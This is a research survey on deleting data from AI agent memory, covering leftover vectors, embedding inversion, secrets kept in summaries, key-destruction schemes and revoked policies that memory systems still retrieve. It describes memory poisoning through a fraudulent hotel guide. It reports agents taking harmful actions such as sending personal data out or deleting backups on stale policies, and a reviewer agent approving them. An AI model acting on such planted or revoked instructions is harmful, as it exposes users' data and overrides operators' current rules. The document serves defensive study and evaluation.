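Only the ChromaDB result clearly shows a deletion that looked complete but wasn't. The HNSW index in FAISS, a software library, has no delete function because removing vectors "would destroy the graph structure", according to the FAISS documentation. A developer who tries to delete a vector gets an error, so they know the vector wasn't deleted.

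The evidence for Weaviate is indirect because the researchers couldn't read its file format. Weaviate records each deletion in a log, so disk use could grow at first even if a later clean-up removed the vectors.

### Turning a vector back into text

The researchers recovered text with Vec2Text, a program that guesses a text, compares the guess's embedding with the target embedding and revises the guess. It recovered 25.5% of the personal names and 46.4% of the places in 98 Wikipedia entries about living people.

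The recovered text matches the original only loosely. On 500 deleted articles, its overlap with the original averaged 0.207 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. When the researchers added heavy random noise to the vectors, Vec2Text still scored about 0.07, because any fluent English shares some words with the original. A test on 50 deleted records containing names and places that appeared nowhere in the remaining data gives stronger evidence. Vec2Text recovered at least one such name or place from each of nine records.

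The program recovered 49.9% of surnames from 1,000 invented patient records. On real intensive-care notes, the overlap was only 0.005. Further training on medical text raised it to 0.077, and a more thorough search for wording raised it to 0.232 on the records the researchers kept for that step.

The results of Chakraborttii and colleagues don't support their further conclusion that an attacker doesn't need to know which embedding model the victim used. They checked only whether the recovered text scored as similar to the original under other models, and on OpenAI embeddings the overlap was 0.020. The danger is greatest for ordinary prose embedded with a well-known open model. But a leftover vector that nobody can read today may become readable with a better program, so operators should protect index files as carefully as the documents.

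### Destroying the key

The proposed remedy, epoch key rotation, gives each user an encryption key for the current period, or epoch. When the user requests deletion, the software does three things:

1. It encrypts the user's vectors with the current key.
2. It destroys that key and creates a new one for later data.
3. It signs a record of the change for auditors.

Without the key, the encrypted vectors look like random numbers. In the tests, recovery fell to zero. The process took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors, while rebuilding the index took 2.25 seconds.

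This works only if nobody can recover the key. Chakraborttii and colleagues found that deleting a key from SQLite, a common small database, leaves it readable in free pages of the file. They recommend keeping keys in separate hardware or a separate key service. The signed record covers the user's identifier, the two epoch numbers and the time, so it shows that the operator recorded a key change but not that every copy of the old key is gone.

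The method also doesn't protect older backups. The software encrypts vectors only at deletion, so last night's backup contains them unencrypted. The paper acknowledges that vectors copied before the key change remain readable, but it counts the same weakness against index rebuilding. It gives rebuilding the same recovery score as soft deletion because an attacker may have copied the file first. A fairer conclusion is that encryption and rebuilding both protect the current file but not earlier copies. To protect backups too, an operator would have to encrypt vectors as they arrive and keep the keys out of the backups.

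Using one key per user works when someone closes an account, but deleting a single file this way would require a separate key for each file. The encrypted vectors also stay in the graph until it is rebuilt, and in the tests the search then found only 90.4% of the results it should have.

### What current engines do

Chakraborttii and colleagues warn that deleted vectors may remain indefinitely. That is too broad, because several engines do remove them eventually.

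Qdrant's *Optimizer* documentation describes a vacuum process that rebuilds the segments of an index without their deleted points. By default, Qdrant vacuums a segment once it has at least 1,000 points and more than 20% of them are marked as deleted. Deleting 10% of the points, as in *Ghost Vectors*, might therefore never trigger the vacuum. But any other rebuild of the segment, for example after a change to the index settings, also drops the deleted points. Lucene, the search library behind Elasticsearch, similarly merges segments over time, as softwaredoug explains.

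Weaviate cleans up its graph every 300 seconds by default, according to its *Vector index* page. This doesn't necessarily free disk space. On the company's forum, ilsg reported in *Disk usage for weaviate and tombstone cleanup* deleting about 600,000 of some 4 million vectors in version 1.28.2. The log recorded completed clean-ups, but disk use didn't fall. A support reply to EVAi_Developer-1, in *Storage Size Not Reducing After Deleting Content Chunks in Weaviate*, explains that the database reclaims space only after merging its files several times. Since version 1.39, however, a background process has replaced old index logs with compact snapshots and then removed the logs, according to Weaviate's *Storage* page.

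The documentation from Chroma, the maker of ChromaDB, matches the test results less well. Chroma tells developers that a record's embedding, document and metadata "will be deleted". But in a report on the project's code site, tazarov writes that the index grows without limit by design, because removing points from the graph takes too much work, and that by default it doesn't reuse deleted slots.

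An operator can rebuild the index with a separate tool described in Chroma Cookbook's *Maintenance*. By default, this tool keeps a backup of the old index, including the vectors the operator wanted to remove. The write-ahead log, where the database records changes before applying them, may also contain those vectors. Chroma Cookbook's *Rebuilding Chroma DB* explains how to recreate a whole collection from this log. Recent versions of Chroma prune the log automatically.

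Delayed removal has some advantages. Pinecone cleans up outdated files in each part of its store every four hours, and warns that caches and replicas may still refer to data that newer data has replaced. Actian's database lets operators recover deleted points until they compact the collection, which helps if someone deletes a genuine document by mistake.

### How deleted text comes back

Soft deletion keeps a chunk out of the model's prompt, which is mainly what someone deleting a fraudulent hotel guide needs. Deleting a patient's records also requires removing the data left in the index, because a thief who copies the index file doesn't need the search function to get at it.

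A soft-deleted vector can still influence the path a search takes. In a small FAISS test, Chakraborttii and colleagues found that 95% of result lists differed between soft deletion and true removal. But their queries were near-copies of the deleted vectors, so the results for ordinary queries would probably differ much less.

A more common danger is that the guide returns as a new record. Many companies run a sync job that regularly compares a shared folder with the index and adds whatever is missing. If the guide is still in the folder, the job will chunk, embed and index it again. Sync jobs can also rewrite chunks when nothing needs updating. In *Using SQLRecordManager*, mgarcia ran one on documents already in the index, and it deleted 37 chunks, added 37 and skipped 100. A list of old chunk identifiers may therefore be useless after the next run.

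Restoring a backup can also bring back the guide, just as a rollback would bring back Alice's old door code. This may happen months later for an unrelated reason, such as a damaged disk, so whoever restores the backup needs the separately stored record of deletions.

The deletion mark can also disappear too early. Aerospike's general-purpose database keeps each mark for as long as the record is on disk, because otherwise the record could return when the database restarts. A replica that missed the deletion may also keep serving the record. In *Issue (Cache Invalidation?) with Bulk Deletion of Objects using Filters*, dhanshew72 found that deleted objects still appeared in later queries on a five-machine Weaviate cluster.

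### Purging one file

Suppose a collection has 10,000 chunks, and 40 of them came from the fraudulent hotel guide. Each chunk has its own identifier and a field naming its source file. A purge could go like this:

1. **Stop new copies.** The operator pauses the sync job and removes the guide from the shared folder. The job also gets a block list with the guide's location and a hash of each chunk, which is a short fingerprint of its exact text.
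2. **List the chunks by file.** A filter on the source field finds all 40, and the operator saves their identifiers and text outside the index as evidence. Filtering by file is safer than deleting identifiers numbered 1 to 40, because an earlier and longer edition may have left a chunk 41.
3. **Look for duplicates.** The operator searches for each hash and also uses each chunk's text as a query. This finds six more chunks from an e-mail attachment that reproduced part of the guide. They have different identifiers and a different source file. The text queries are necessary because a single changed character gives a different hash, and so does a chunk that starts one sentence later.
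4. **Delete by identifier.** The operator submits all 46 identifiers and compares the number deleted with the number expected. The delete call that Chroma documents returns this number. A success message alone is weak evidence, since in Actian's database deleting a point that doesn't exist also succeeds.

The attachment also has to go from wherever the sync job found it, and its location and hashes belong on the block list. The operator can then check the result:

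| Check | Expected result | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the 46 identifiers on every replica | Nothing | A replica missed the deletion |
| Filter by both source files | Nothing | Some chunks had identifiers missing from the list |
| Count the whole collection | 9,954 chunks | The deletion removed too much or too little |
| Search with the text of each deleted chunk | No copies | A duplicate has another identifier |
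| Ask ordinary hotel questions | The genuine policy appears | Removal damaged the graph |
| Run the sync job once and repeat the searches | No copies | The job found another source |
| Restore a backup to a test system, apply the deletion list and repeat the searches | No copies | The list is incomplete |

The count is reliable only while nothing else is writing to the collection, so the operator should run it before the sync job restarts. None of these checks covers summaries or agent memories that repeat the guide, so the operator has to find those separately.

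For a poisoned guide, the operator could stop here and leave the physical clean-up to the engine. If the file contained private data, the saved evidence would be another copy to delete, and the operator would also have to remove the leftover vectors. In Qdrant, even if all 46 chunks were in one segment of 1,000 points, they would make up only 4.6% of it, well below the 20% threshold that starts the vacuum. The operator could lower that threshold or force a rebuild by changing an index setting. In Chroma, the operator would have to rebuild the index, delete the backup that the tool keeps and check the write-ahead log. Older backups would still contain the data until they expire or someone deletes them.

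## June to November 2026: deleted content that survives in summaries

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to forget the message with her new door code, 74200. The software deletes the message and rebuilds the vector index without it. The assistant can still give out the code because it had already copied the code into a stored fact, a summary of that day and an entry in her profile.

Ding and colleagues found that systems that forget at all mostly do so by lowering the weight of old memories, which leaves the text in the store. Selective replay and MemoRepair go further and withdraw derived copies such as Alice's summary. From June 2026, other researchers measured how much deleted content the copies reveal and looked for more reliable ways to remove them.

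### Five ways to delete a secret

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, hid random codes in the user's messages in 50 chat histories. They deleted the codes in five ways and then tried to get the agent to reveal them. The table gives the results for Google's Gemma 3 12B when the memory stored key facts from each conversation:

| What the software did | Codes still recoverable |
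|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% |
| Removed the code from the raw record only | 21% |
| Removed it from the raw record and rewrote the summary from the cleaned text | 0% |
| Removed it from the raw record and the summary | 0% |
| Replaced it with "[REDACTED]" in both | 0% |

With GPT-4o-mini, cleaning only the raw record left 22% of the codes recoverable. When the memory stored raw messages and no summaries, the same method cut recovery on Gemma from 79% to zero.

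The first two rows match because the second method doesn't change the summary. About a fifth of the codes were copied into a summary and later recovered from it. Ordinary facts probably survive more often than random codes. In a related test, summarising barely changed Gemma's recall of facts that can be reworded (0.44 before and 0.43 after), but lowered its recall of exact strings from 0.40 to 0.37. Summaries tend to keep claims that can be reworded, such as a false claim that Alice always books through a certain agency.

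The zeros show only that the exact string was gone. The test searched for the same string the software had removed, so it couldn't detect a paraphrase, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. For ordinary facts, rewriting the summary is the safest of the three methods that worked, because the software doesn't have to recognise the fact in the summary's own wording. It still has to find every message that states the fact.

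### One agent that knew and one that never did

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, tested deletion with pairs of agents. Both agents in a pair have the same model, background records and instructions. One receives a message with a secret and the other receives a neutral message. The software then builds a summary of each agent's records, deletes the message and asks each agent for the secret. The result for N pairs is

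Δ = (1/N) Σᵢ (Eᵢ − Cᵢ)

Eᵢ is 1 if the exposed agent in pair i outputs the exact secret, and Cᵢ is 1 if the unexposed agent does. Subtracting C removes correct answers that come from lucky guesses or from what the model had already learned.

In two test sets of 200 pairs each, a single question to Qwen2.5-7B recovered the secret from 136 of the exposed agents in the first set and 128 in the second, and from none of the others, so Δ was 0.68 and 0.64.

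The test made recovery easy because its "summary" was the stored records joined word for word, and the entire memory went into the prompt. The agents would have recovered even more, but a quarter of the secrets were split across several records, and they never reassembled any of those. They gave 91% and 85% of the rest.

A second experiment shows that an agent can reassemble a deleted secret if it has the rule for doing so. The secrets were codes made of a region, a word and a number. After the deletion, the complete code appeared nowhere in memory, so searching the store for it would have found nothing. But its three parts survived in separate records, along with a public rule for joining them. Across three small models and two test sets, Δ was between 0.62 and 0.99.

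When the researchers also removed the number, no agent produced a complete code. But the region and the word still appeared in 66% to 100% of replies, so a test that counts only complete secrets can miss a partial leak.

Deleting or rebuilding every summary linked to the deleted message reduced recovery to zero. The benchmark had a perfect record of those links, which a real system may not have.

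### Leaks that score zero

An audit can miss a leak because of the answer format. In one version of the test, models had to put their answers in a field called "final_prediction", but the scoring program read a different field. Mistral-7B and Phi-3 both scored zero, although their replies contained the secret in 77 and 78 of 104 cases, respectively. When the formats matched, they scored 72% and 75%.

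An auditor should therefore search the full replies as well as the scored field. Even this would miss a paraphrase.

Asking an agent for the secret can also create a new copy of it if the agent saves its answers. Saleh and colleagues took 76 cases in which Qwen had revealed the secret and asked again in a fresh session. Qwen gave the secret in 64 cases when it could not save its earlier answer, and in all 76 when it could. Mistral and Phi-3 showed no consistent effect. It is still safer to question a copy of the memory or turn saving off during the audit.

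### Auditing for a planted falsehood

Saleh and colleagues tested only invented secrets, but comparing paired agents would probably also work for a planted falsehood. The unexposed agent would matter even more in that case, because it might recommend a particular booking agency for ordinary reasons, while it would almost never guess a random code.

Suppose a tester gives a poisoned hotel guide to one agent, runs the clean-up and then makes 100 hotel requests. A second agent never sees the guide, and a third sees it but gets no clean-up. With invented numbers:

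| Agent | Recommends the agency |
|---|---|
| Saw the guide, then cleaned | 30 of 100 |
| Never saw the guide | 4 of 100 |
| Saw the guide, not cleaned | 80 of 100 |

The guide still accounts for 30 − 4 = 26 recommendations. It originally accounted for 80 − 4 = 76, so the clean-up removed 50 of them, or about two thirds. AfterDeleteBench has no equivalent of the third agent, so it can't measure how much of a secret's effect the deletion removed. A gap of only two or three recommendations could be due to chance, and the tester would need to run more requests to find out.

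This would work best as a rehearsal on test agents. After a real incident, the operator would have to build the unexposed agent by restoring an old snapshot and replaying every later session without the guide, which is about as much work as repairing the memory.

### When users ask an agent to forget

*HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) compared the same agent before and after a user asked it to forget one fact and changed another. Each of the 100 test histories contained a chain of related facts. For example, if Alice moves to another office, her parking space may change too. After the request, the agent had to withhold the deleted fact and give the new answer to questions that depended on the changed one.

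An answer counted only if the agent had also answered correctly before the request. This condition is essential, because an agent with no memory at all passed 94 of the 100 deletion checks simply by never having known the facts. The results with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna were:

| Memory system | Deletions that worked | Dependent answers updated |
|---|---|---|
| MilaMem | 47% | 3.1% |
| Letta | 19% | 3.7% |
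| Mem0 | 0% | 2.4% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 0% | 3.7% |
| Recent history placed in the prompt | 0% | 0.6% |

The three zeros for deletion are weak evidence about the products themselves. Mem0 can delete a memory by its identifier, but the test's connection to Mem0 did not include that command. HippoRAG 2, which stores facts in a graph, deletes only passages that match the request word for word. The third system had no delete command.

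MilaMem, which Goel and colleagues built themselves, hides a deleted memory from search but keeps it in a raw log. The 47% is therefore the share of facts that it stopped revealing, not erased. The test also saved each exchange as a new memory, including the agent's correct answer just before the deletion request. This made deletion harder, but many real agents also save their own answers.

Scores for dependent answers are low partly because any answer that mentioned both the old and new values failed. But even when a correct answer beforehand wasn't required, the best score was 14.6%, so correcting one fact in a memory doesn't correct the conclusions that depend on it.

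*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) introduced a larger test of requests to forget information, phrased in ordinary language, with 1,742 questions about 50 long dialogues. According to Goel and colleagues, no system fully carried out more than 1.5% of the requests. The systems either left the information recoverable or deleted far more than the user had asked them to.

### Keeping facts with other support

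Biringa, Yannul and colleagues (2026), in *Stashbird*, describe a memory system that records which conversations support each fact. If P(x) is the set of conversations that support fact x, deleting conversation d changes it to

P(x) ← P(x) ∖ {d}

After a conversation is deleted, Stashbird deletes any fact that no remaining conversation supports. Suppose Alice mentioned her door code in one conversation and her home city in that conversation and two others. Deleting the first conversation removes the code but not the city. Stashbird also takes its summaries of related people and things out of search until it has rewritten them.

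In 263 test deletions, this method removed every fact that had lost its support and kept every fact that still had some. Deleting only the conversation left all the unsupported facts in place. Deleting everything connected to the conversation wrongly removed supported facts 481 times. The researchers supplied the correct links, so the test shows that the method works when the links are right, but not whether a model would record them correctly.

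The rule makes sense for a retracted source but can be wrong for other deletions. If Alice wants her home city forgotten, she presumably wants it gone no matter how often she mentioned it.

A more serious limitation is that Stashbird leaves its conversation summaries and rolling checkpoints unchanged, so Alice's daily summary would still contain the code. Stashbird also loads the checkpoint when it processes new messages, so the model could copy the code into a new memory.

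### Keys that depend on other keys

In November 2026, Ameur and colleagues presented Linera, which makes derived copies unreadable without having to find them. It encrypts every message and memory, and a memory's key depends on the keys of everything the model saw when writing it:

key(message) = F(S, tag of the message)

key(memory) = H(keys of its inputs, F(S, tag of the memory))

S is the store's secret, F produces a separate value for each tag, and H combines the values into one key. To read Alice's profile entry, the software needs the key of the daily summary, and for that it needs the key of her original message. If it can no longer compute the message's key, it can't read the summary or the profile entry either.

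Linera has to destroy one message's key while keeping all the others, so it arranges the keys in a tree. Each key produces the two below it, and nobody can work out a key from the ones below. With four messages, S produces keys A and B, A produces the keys for messages 1 and 2, and B produces the keys for messages 3 and 4. To forget message 1, the software keeps B and message 2's key but destroys S, A and message 1's key. Linera can also forget a faulty summary without forgetting its source, because part of each memory's key comes from the tree and is unique to that memory.

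Unlike the key rotation in *Ghost Vectors*, Linera's protection also covers old backups, because they hold only encrypted text. It fails if a backup also contains an old copy of S, so operators have to store S separately.

To test it, Ameur and colleagues planted door codes and similar secrets in LoCoMo conversations and had a model write the memories. They then deleted the messages containing the secrets, and gave an imaginary thief every file and the current keys:

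| Method | Small model: secrets recovered, of 35 | Larger model: secrets recovered, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 35 | 70 |
| A separate key for each memory or period | 22 | 67 |
| Linera, counting only the three most similar inputs | 3 | 13 |
| Linera, counting every input | 0 | 0 |

Separate keys protect the deleted message but not the copies the model made. The larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, had written 60 of the 71 exact secrets into other memories. The count of recovered content also includes looser matches, where the thief learned only the topic or picked the right sentence out of 100 candidates. The comparison leaves out systems such as MemoRepair, which would have withdrawn many of the copies but would not have protected old backups.

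The third row shows the danger of guessing which inputs mattered. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, likewise argues for counting every message in the model's context as an input. In one example, a user says that they live in Paris. After the two messages that name the city are deleted, a reader can still work it out from later replies. Limiting the model to the latest messages doesn't help either, because the information can carry over from each reply to the next.

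### What else disappears

Counting every input means that Linera also destroys memories that have nothing to do with the secret. Suppose a user deletes a random share p of their messages, and a memory came from f messages. Each message survives with probability 1 − p, and the memory survives only if all f do:

P(memory survives) = (1 − p)^f

If the user deletes 1% of the messages, the losses are:

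- **Four messages:** 1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 4%
- **140 messages:** 1 − 0.99¹⁴⁰ ≈ 75%

A typical memory program is closer to the second case, because it reads a whole session plus earlier summaries. In the test with Qwen2.5-7B, each memory traced back to an average of 181.5 messages, and deleting 1% of messages destroyed 73.0% of the memories. Using that average in the formula gives 84%, which is too high because some memories have far fewer sources. Applying the formula to each memory separately gives 77.2%.

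Real deletions are probably less destructive than random ones, since messages about one topic tend to come close together and contribute to many of the same memories. But forgetting even a single message destroyed 58 of 967 memories on average in the run with the smaller model.

The loss was worse in Mem0, which by default shows the model the last ten messages whenever it writes a memory. Ameur and colleagues gave Mem0 six messages and asked it to forget the secrets in two of them. Mem0's own delete command left all three secrets in its files. With Linera, none remained, but only one of 11 memories survived, and in a longer run only three of 130 did.

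### Smaller windows and rewriting

One remedy is to show the model fewer messages at a time. The table gives results for a small model on two conversations. The answer score measures overlap with the correct answers before any deletion:

| What the model reads when writing | Average messages behind a memory | Memories lost when 1% of messages go | Memories lost when 10% go | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
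| 2 messages | 2.0 | 2.0% | 18.6% | 23.5 |
| 4 messages | 3.8 | 3.9% | 33.0% | 24.1 |
| 8 messages | 7.0 | 7.0% | 51.7% | 20.7 |
| 16 messages | 11.7 | 12.0% | 66.8% | 18.2 |
| A session and earlier summaries | 126.2 | 64.4% | 100.0% | 12.9 |

Smaller windows also gave better answers here, probably because the model had less to leave out. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, scoring 31.8 with four-message windows and 27.8 with whole sessions. A much stronger model might handle whole sessions better, but the researchers tested none above 7 billion parameters. A model that sees only four messages also can't write a memory that connects events from different weeks.

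Small windows without linked keys make the problem slightly worse. Qwen2.5-7B copied 68 of the 71 secrets word for word when it read four messages at a time, compared with 60 when it read whole sessions.

The other remedy is for the model to rewrite the lost memories from the remaining messages. When each memory covered a whole session, deleting 1% of the messages cut Qwen2.5-7B's answer score from 27.8 to 13.8. Rewriting the memories for 169 sessions took 19 minutes on one GPU and raised the score to 27.9. When each memory covered a four-message window, the score fell only from 31.8 to 30.7, and rewriting the memories for 57 windows restored it. These scores cover only questions whose answers were in the surviving messages.

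Small windows and rewriting make Linera's guarantee practical for private data. Withdrawing a poisoned hotel guide would be enough, and destroying the keys would also destroy evidence.

### The same fact in other messages

Linera removes everything that came from a message, but not the same information in another message. If Alice gave her door code in two messages, deleting one leaves the code readable in the other. Ameur and colleagues state this limit, and also that Linera can't remove what the model learned in training or copies that left the system before the deletion.

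*MemCut* (2026) suggests that the first limit matters a great deal for personal facts. The researchers deleted the message that disclosed each of 456 facts and everything the system had derived from it. Across the systems, 85% to 99% of the facts could still be recovered from the rest of the store, compared with 94% to 100% before deletion. In one system that stored raw messages, the assistant's correct answers fell from 91–95% to 57–60%, which could make the deletion look more effective than it was.

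Only 1.8% of the evidence came from the same session as the disclosure. A further clean-up searched for related messages and could delete up to ten per fact, enough to remove all the evidence the researchers had marked. It still left 48% to 86% of the facts recoverable, including 59% to 62% even in the system that stored raw messages and kept no summaries.

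## September 2026: records marked invalid but still retrieved

Many agent-memory systems, such as Yadav's MemStrata, keep replaced facts and mark them invalid. *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, published in September 2026, tested whether searches skip the marked records.

### Why keep old records

Suppose a company lowers its hotel limit from 180 to 150 euros on 1 September, but its assistant's memory doesn't receive the new rule until 10 September. On 5 September the assistant books a 170-euro room. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording both the period when each fact was true and the period when the memory contained it. An auditor could then see that the booking broke the rule in force but followed the only rule the assistant had.

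Graphiti keeps both periods and uses a language model to find older facts that a new fact contradicts (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, *Zep*, 2025).

An agent also needs old records for questions about the past. In *PACMI*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore rank replaced records lower instead of deleting them. For a question about the present, their system adds 0.12 to the score of an active record and subtracts 0.22 from that of a replaced one. For a question about the past, it favours the replaced record. Such a penalty doesn't guarantee that the old record stays out of the prompt.

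Another reason to keep old records is to recover from a mistaken update. Microsoft's *Temporal tables* describes a database feature that keeps earlier versions of changed rows, partly so that operators can undo accidental changes. If a memory system wrongly concludes that a new rule has replaced an old one, someone can remove the invalid mark from the old rule, whereas a deleted rule would have to be restored from a backup.

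US healthcare organisations must keep certain written policies for six years after they were last in effect (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020), but an archive that the agent never searches would meet this requirement. An old policy needs to be in the agent's memory only if the agent has to answer questions about it.

### Five systems and nine scenarios

*Revoked but Still Authoritative* tested memory systems in nine scenarios. In eight, each system received a revoked policy that allowed a harmful action, such as staff sending personal data to outside vendors, and a current policy that forbade it. In the ninth, the revoked record was an order to grant access.

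They then asked an ordinary question, passed the search results to a model and had it choose between a safe and an unsafe action. They ran each scenario ten times on each of nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, for a total of 810 trials for each configuration and remedy. The models received the text of the records but not their dates or status.

The researchers filled the memories in two ways. In direct insertion, they wrote both policies in the system's own format and, where possible, marked the old one as revoked. In indirect insertion, they supplied ordinary text about the change and left the system to recognise that one policy had replaced the other. The five systems were Graphiti, Zep (which uses Graphiti's engine), Mem0, and two open-source projects called LangMem and cognee. The researchers ran Mem0 with two settings:

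| System | Direct insertion | Indirect insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Old policy marked but returned | Revocation recorded in 4 of 9 scenarios |
| Mem0, default | Old policy marked and withheld | Both policies kept, neither marked |
| Mem0, expired records switched on | Old policy marked but returned | Both policies kept, neither marked |
| LangMem | Old policy deleted | Both policies kept, neither marked |
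| cognee | Old policy deleted | Both policies kept, neither marked |
| Zep Community Edition | Not possible | Revocation recorded in 6 of 9 scenarios, but hidden from the application |

Revocation can therefore fail at three points. With indirect insertion, Mem0, LangMem and cognee never recorded the revocation. Zep recorded it in most scenarios but returned the old facts without their status, so an application couldn't filter them out. Graphiti showed the status to the application but didn't use it when searching, and Mem0 did the same once the researchers had switched expired records on.

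The claim in the paper's abstract that no system enforces revocation by default is too strong, because Mem0's default filter withheld every record that the researchers had marked as expired. According to Mem0's *Memory Expiration*, searches include expired records only if the developer sets the "show_expired" option. But memories without an expiry date never expire, so the filter doesn't withhold them.

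The result for Zep is also partly out of date. Zep no longer supports the Community Edition. Zep's *Searching the Graph* shows that applications using the hosted service can limit a search to facts with no end date, although they have to add this filter themselves.

### How often agents followed the revoked policy

The researchers measured unsafe actions end to end on the two configurations that returned records marked invalid: Graphiti, and Mem0 set to return expired records. On both, the search ranked the revoked policy first in all 81 combinations of scenario and model.

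This is less evidence than it seems, because the 81 combinations come from only nine scenarios and the search doesn't depend on which model reads the results. The researchers also wrote the policies, and they suggest that the revoked ones ranked first because their wording was more absolute. A real company's old policies might rank lower, but they could still reach the prompt.

Agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials, or 43.1%. The rate was 44.2% on Graphiti and 42.1% on Mem0. By model, it ranged from 15.0% for Grok-4-Fast to 60.0% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, with GPT-5.5 at 33.3%. More capable models were not consistently safer.

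The overall rate depends heavily on the choice of scenarios. In the four scenarios where the system prompt contained no relevant safety rule, agents took the unsafe action 81.0% of the time. In the five where the prompt forbade the action, they took it 12.9% of the time, and 83 of those 116 unsafe actions came from one scenario about deleting backups. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't show how much a safety rule helps.

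The comparison between Mem0's two settings is stronger evidence. Changing one search option while keeping the data identical raised the unsafe-action rate from zero to 42.1%. The stored old policy caused harm only when the search returned it.

The researchers call it standard practice to give the model only the text of each record. But the sample prompt Rasmussen and colleagues published for Zep prints a date range beside each fact, as does the recipe in Zep's *Get Most Relevant Facts for an Arbitrary Query*. In the tests by Ahmed and colleagues, large models used explicit end dates almost perfectly. An agent that sees these dates might therefore do much better than the 43.1% result, but the researchers didn't test this.

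Another option is to rewrite the fact to say what changed. Zep's *Beyond Static Graphs* describes a version of Graphiti that did this when a fact was replaced. For example, "Maria works as a junior manager" became a sentence saying that she worked as one until her promotion. A model could then recognise the fact as old even if the application passed on only the text.

### Filtering before the agent reads

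The researchers compared several remedies on the same two configurations:

| Remedy | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| A prompt telling the model to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| An output filter that checks the chosen action against current policy | 18.1% |
| A retrieval filter that excludes records marked as revoked | 0% |

The prompt warning helped little because the model couldn't tell which policy was superseded. With Google's Gemma-3-27B, the rate rose from 38.9% to 43.3%. The output filter did better, but the researchers had given it the text of the revoked policies, which a real filter might not have.

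The retrieval filter removes records that the store reports as revoked. Unsurprisingly, this stopped the unsafe actions, since the only policy left in the prompt forbade them. But the filter still passes on a replaced record if the system never noticed the replacement. If the store hides whether a record is revoked, as Zep Community Edition does, the application can't use the filter.

In a separate test on Graphiti, agents had imitation tools, such as a command line that recorded commands without running them. Agents used a dangerous tool in 62 of 360 runs with no defence and in 8 with the retrieval filter. A guardrail that refused dangerous commands didn't change the total, because it didn't recognise most of the actions the old policy had encouraged.

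A filter can also lower accuracy if the marks are wrong. Vinayaka (2026), in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, tested three models on questions about changing facts. Dropping facts labelled as outdated raised accuracy by 19 to 23 percentage points when every label was correct. When Vinayaka randomly changed about half of the labels, dropping the facts labelled as outdated lowered accuracy by about 18 points.

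Losing current facts hurt accuracy more than keeping outdated ones. In a test with Claude Haiku 4.5 and a 20% error rate, the filter still improved accuracy by 18.0 points when the errors kept outdated facts. When the errors removed current facts, the improvement was only 4.7 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

### A guard for stores without marks

For applications that can't rely on the store's marks, the researchers built a guard that checks search results before the agent reads them. It first withholds any record that the store reports as revoked. It then looks for pairs of records that seem to contradict each other and withholds the older record in each pair. The guard deletes nothing, and it gives the application the withheld records separately, with a reason for each.

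To decide whether records x and y are about the same subject, the guard compares their sets of main words, W(x) and W(y):

overlap(x, y) = |W(x) ∩ W(y)| / min(|W(x)|, |W(y)|)

Two records conflict if their overlap is at least 0.45 and they have opposite words, different numbers, or a different count of negative words such as "not".

This test can catch the change from a 180-euro hotel limit to a 150-euro one, but it can also confuse two rules that are both in force, such as "Hotel rooms up to 150 euros a night need no manager approval" and "Train tickets up to 90 euros need no manager approval". Leaving out the numbers, the second rule has six main words, and four of them (euros, need, manager, approval) are also in the first. The overlap is 0.67 and the numbers differ, so the guard would withhold whichever rule is older.

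Where the store had marked the old policy, the guard matched the retrieval filter, as expected, since it reads the same mark. Indirect insertion was a better test of its second step. The table gives the unsafe-action rates that the researchers report for it:

| System | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, two settings | 0.6% and 3.0% | 0% and 0% |
| Zep | 44.9% | 38.9% |
| cognee | 5.4% | 6.5% |
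| Graphiti | 10.0% | 10.2% |

The first Mem0 figures include the retrieval filter, which had no marks to act on. Every system except Zep had low rates even without the guard, perhaps because the text supplied to the other systems also explained that the policy had changed.

The guard caught only 4 of 14 revoked records on Zep. Zep had split each policy into several facts and revoked only some of them, and the returned text didn't show which ones.

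Under indirect insertion, the guard withheld 22 of the 132 records counted as current across all the systems, or one in six. Some of the 22 may be old policies that the guard was right to withhold. Mem0, LangMem and cognee had all kept the old policies, but the researchers list no revoked records for them in this test.

An early version of the guard was much more dangerous. When two conflicting records had no dates, it inferred their ages from their order in the search results, which are sorted by relevance. In one store without dates, the guard withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one. This raised the agent's unsafe-action rate to 100%, from 0% when it received both policies. The final version keeps both records if it can't determine which is older, and reports the conflict to the application.

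### Why checking the origin doesn't help

As with the shop's old refund policy, an origin label or signature doesn't show that a company has revoked one of its own policies, because revoking it doesn't change the policy's author or text.

A link to the original source has the same limitation. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six memories and let them check the sources of two before making a decision. One memory contained a prohibition that a newer record had withdrawn. Its link still led to the right source, and anyone who followed it would also see the newer record, marked as current.

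In the main test, agents chose to check that memory about one time in five, and 77.3% of their decisions followed the outdated prohibition. When Nakayashiki used one of the two checks on that memory, 145 of 150 decisions followed the current record. The result suggests that models can use a newer record if they see it and its status, although Nakayashiki knew in advance which memory to check and a real operator wouldn't.

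### When the agent saves its decision

The retrieval filter removes the revoked policy but not a decision an agent has already based on it. The researchers tested this on Graphiti by saving the first agent's unsafe decision and giving related tasks to later agents with the filter on.

When they wrote the decision into memory as an explicit record, the next agent took the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs, and the third later agent did so in 83.1%. When they sent the decision through Graphiti's normal process for adding text, the rates were 7.5% and 12.8%. Graphiti stored only 43 of the 358 decisions and marked 21 of those as superseded. All these figures cover only runs in which the first agent had already acted unsafely, so they don't estimate how often later agents would act unsafely across all tasks.

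A second agent that reviews the decision offers little protection if it searches the same memory without a filter. In another test, the reviewer chose the unsafe action in 341 of the 354 runs where the first agent had. Both agents ran on the same model, which probably explains part of the agreement. Filtering every agent's searches from the start reduced unsafe actions to zero.

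## Late 2026: deletion, restore and audit controls in current products

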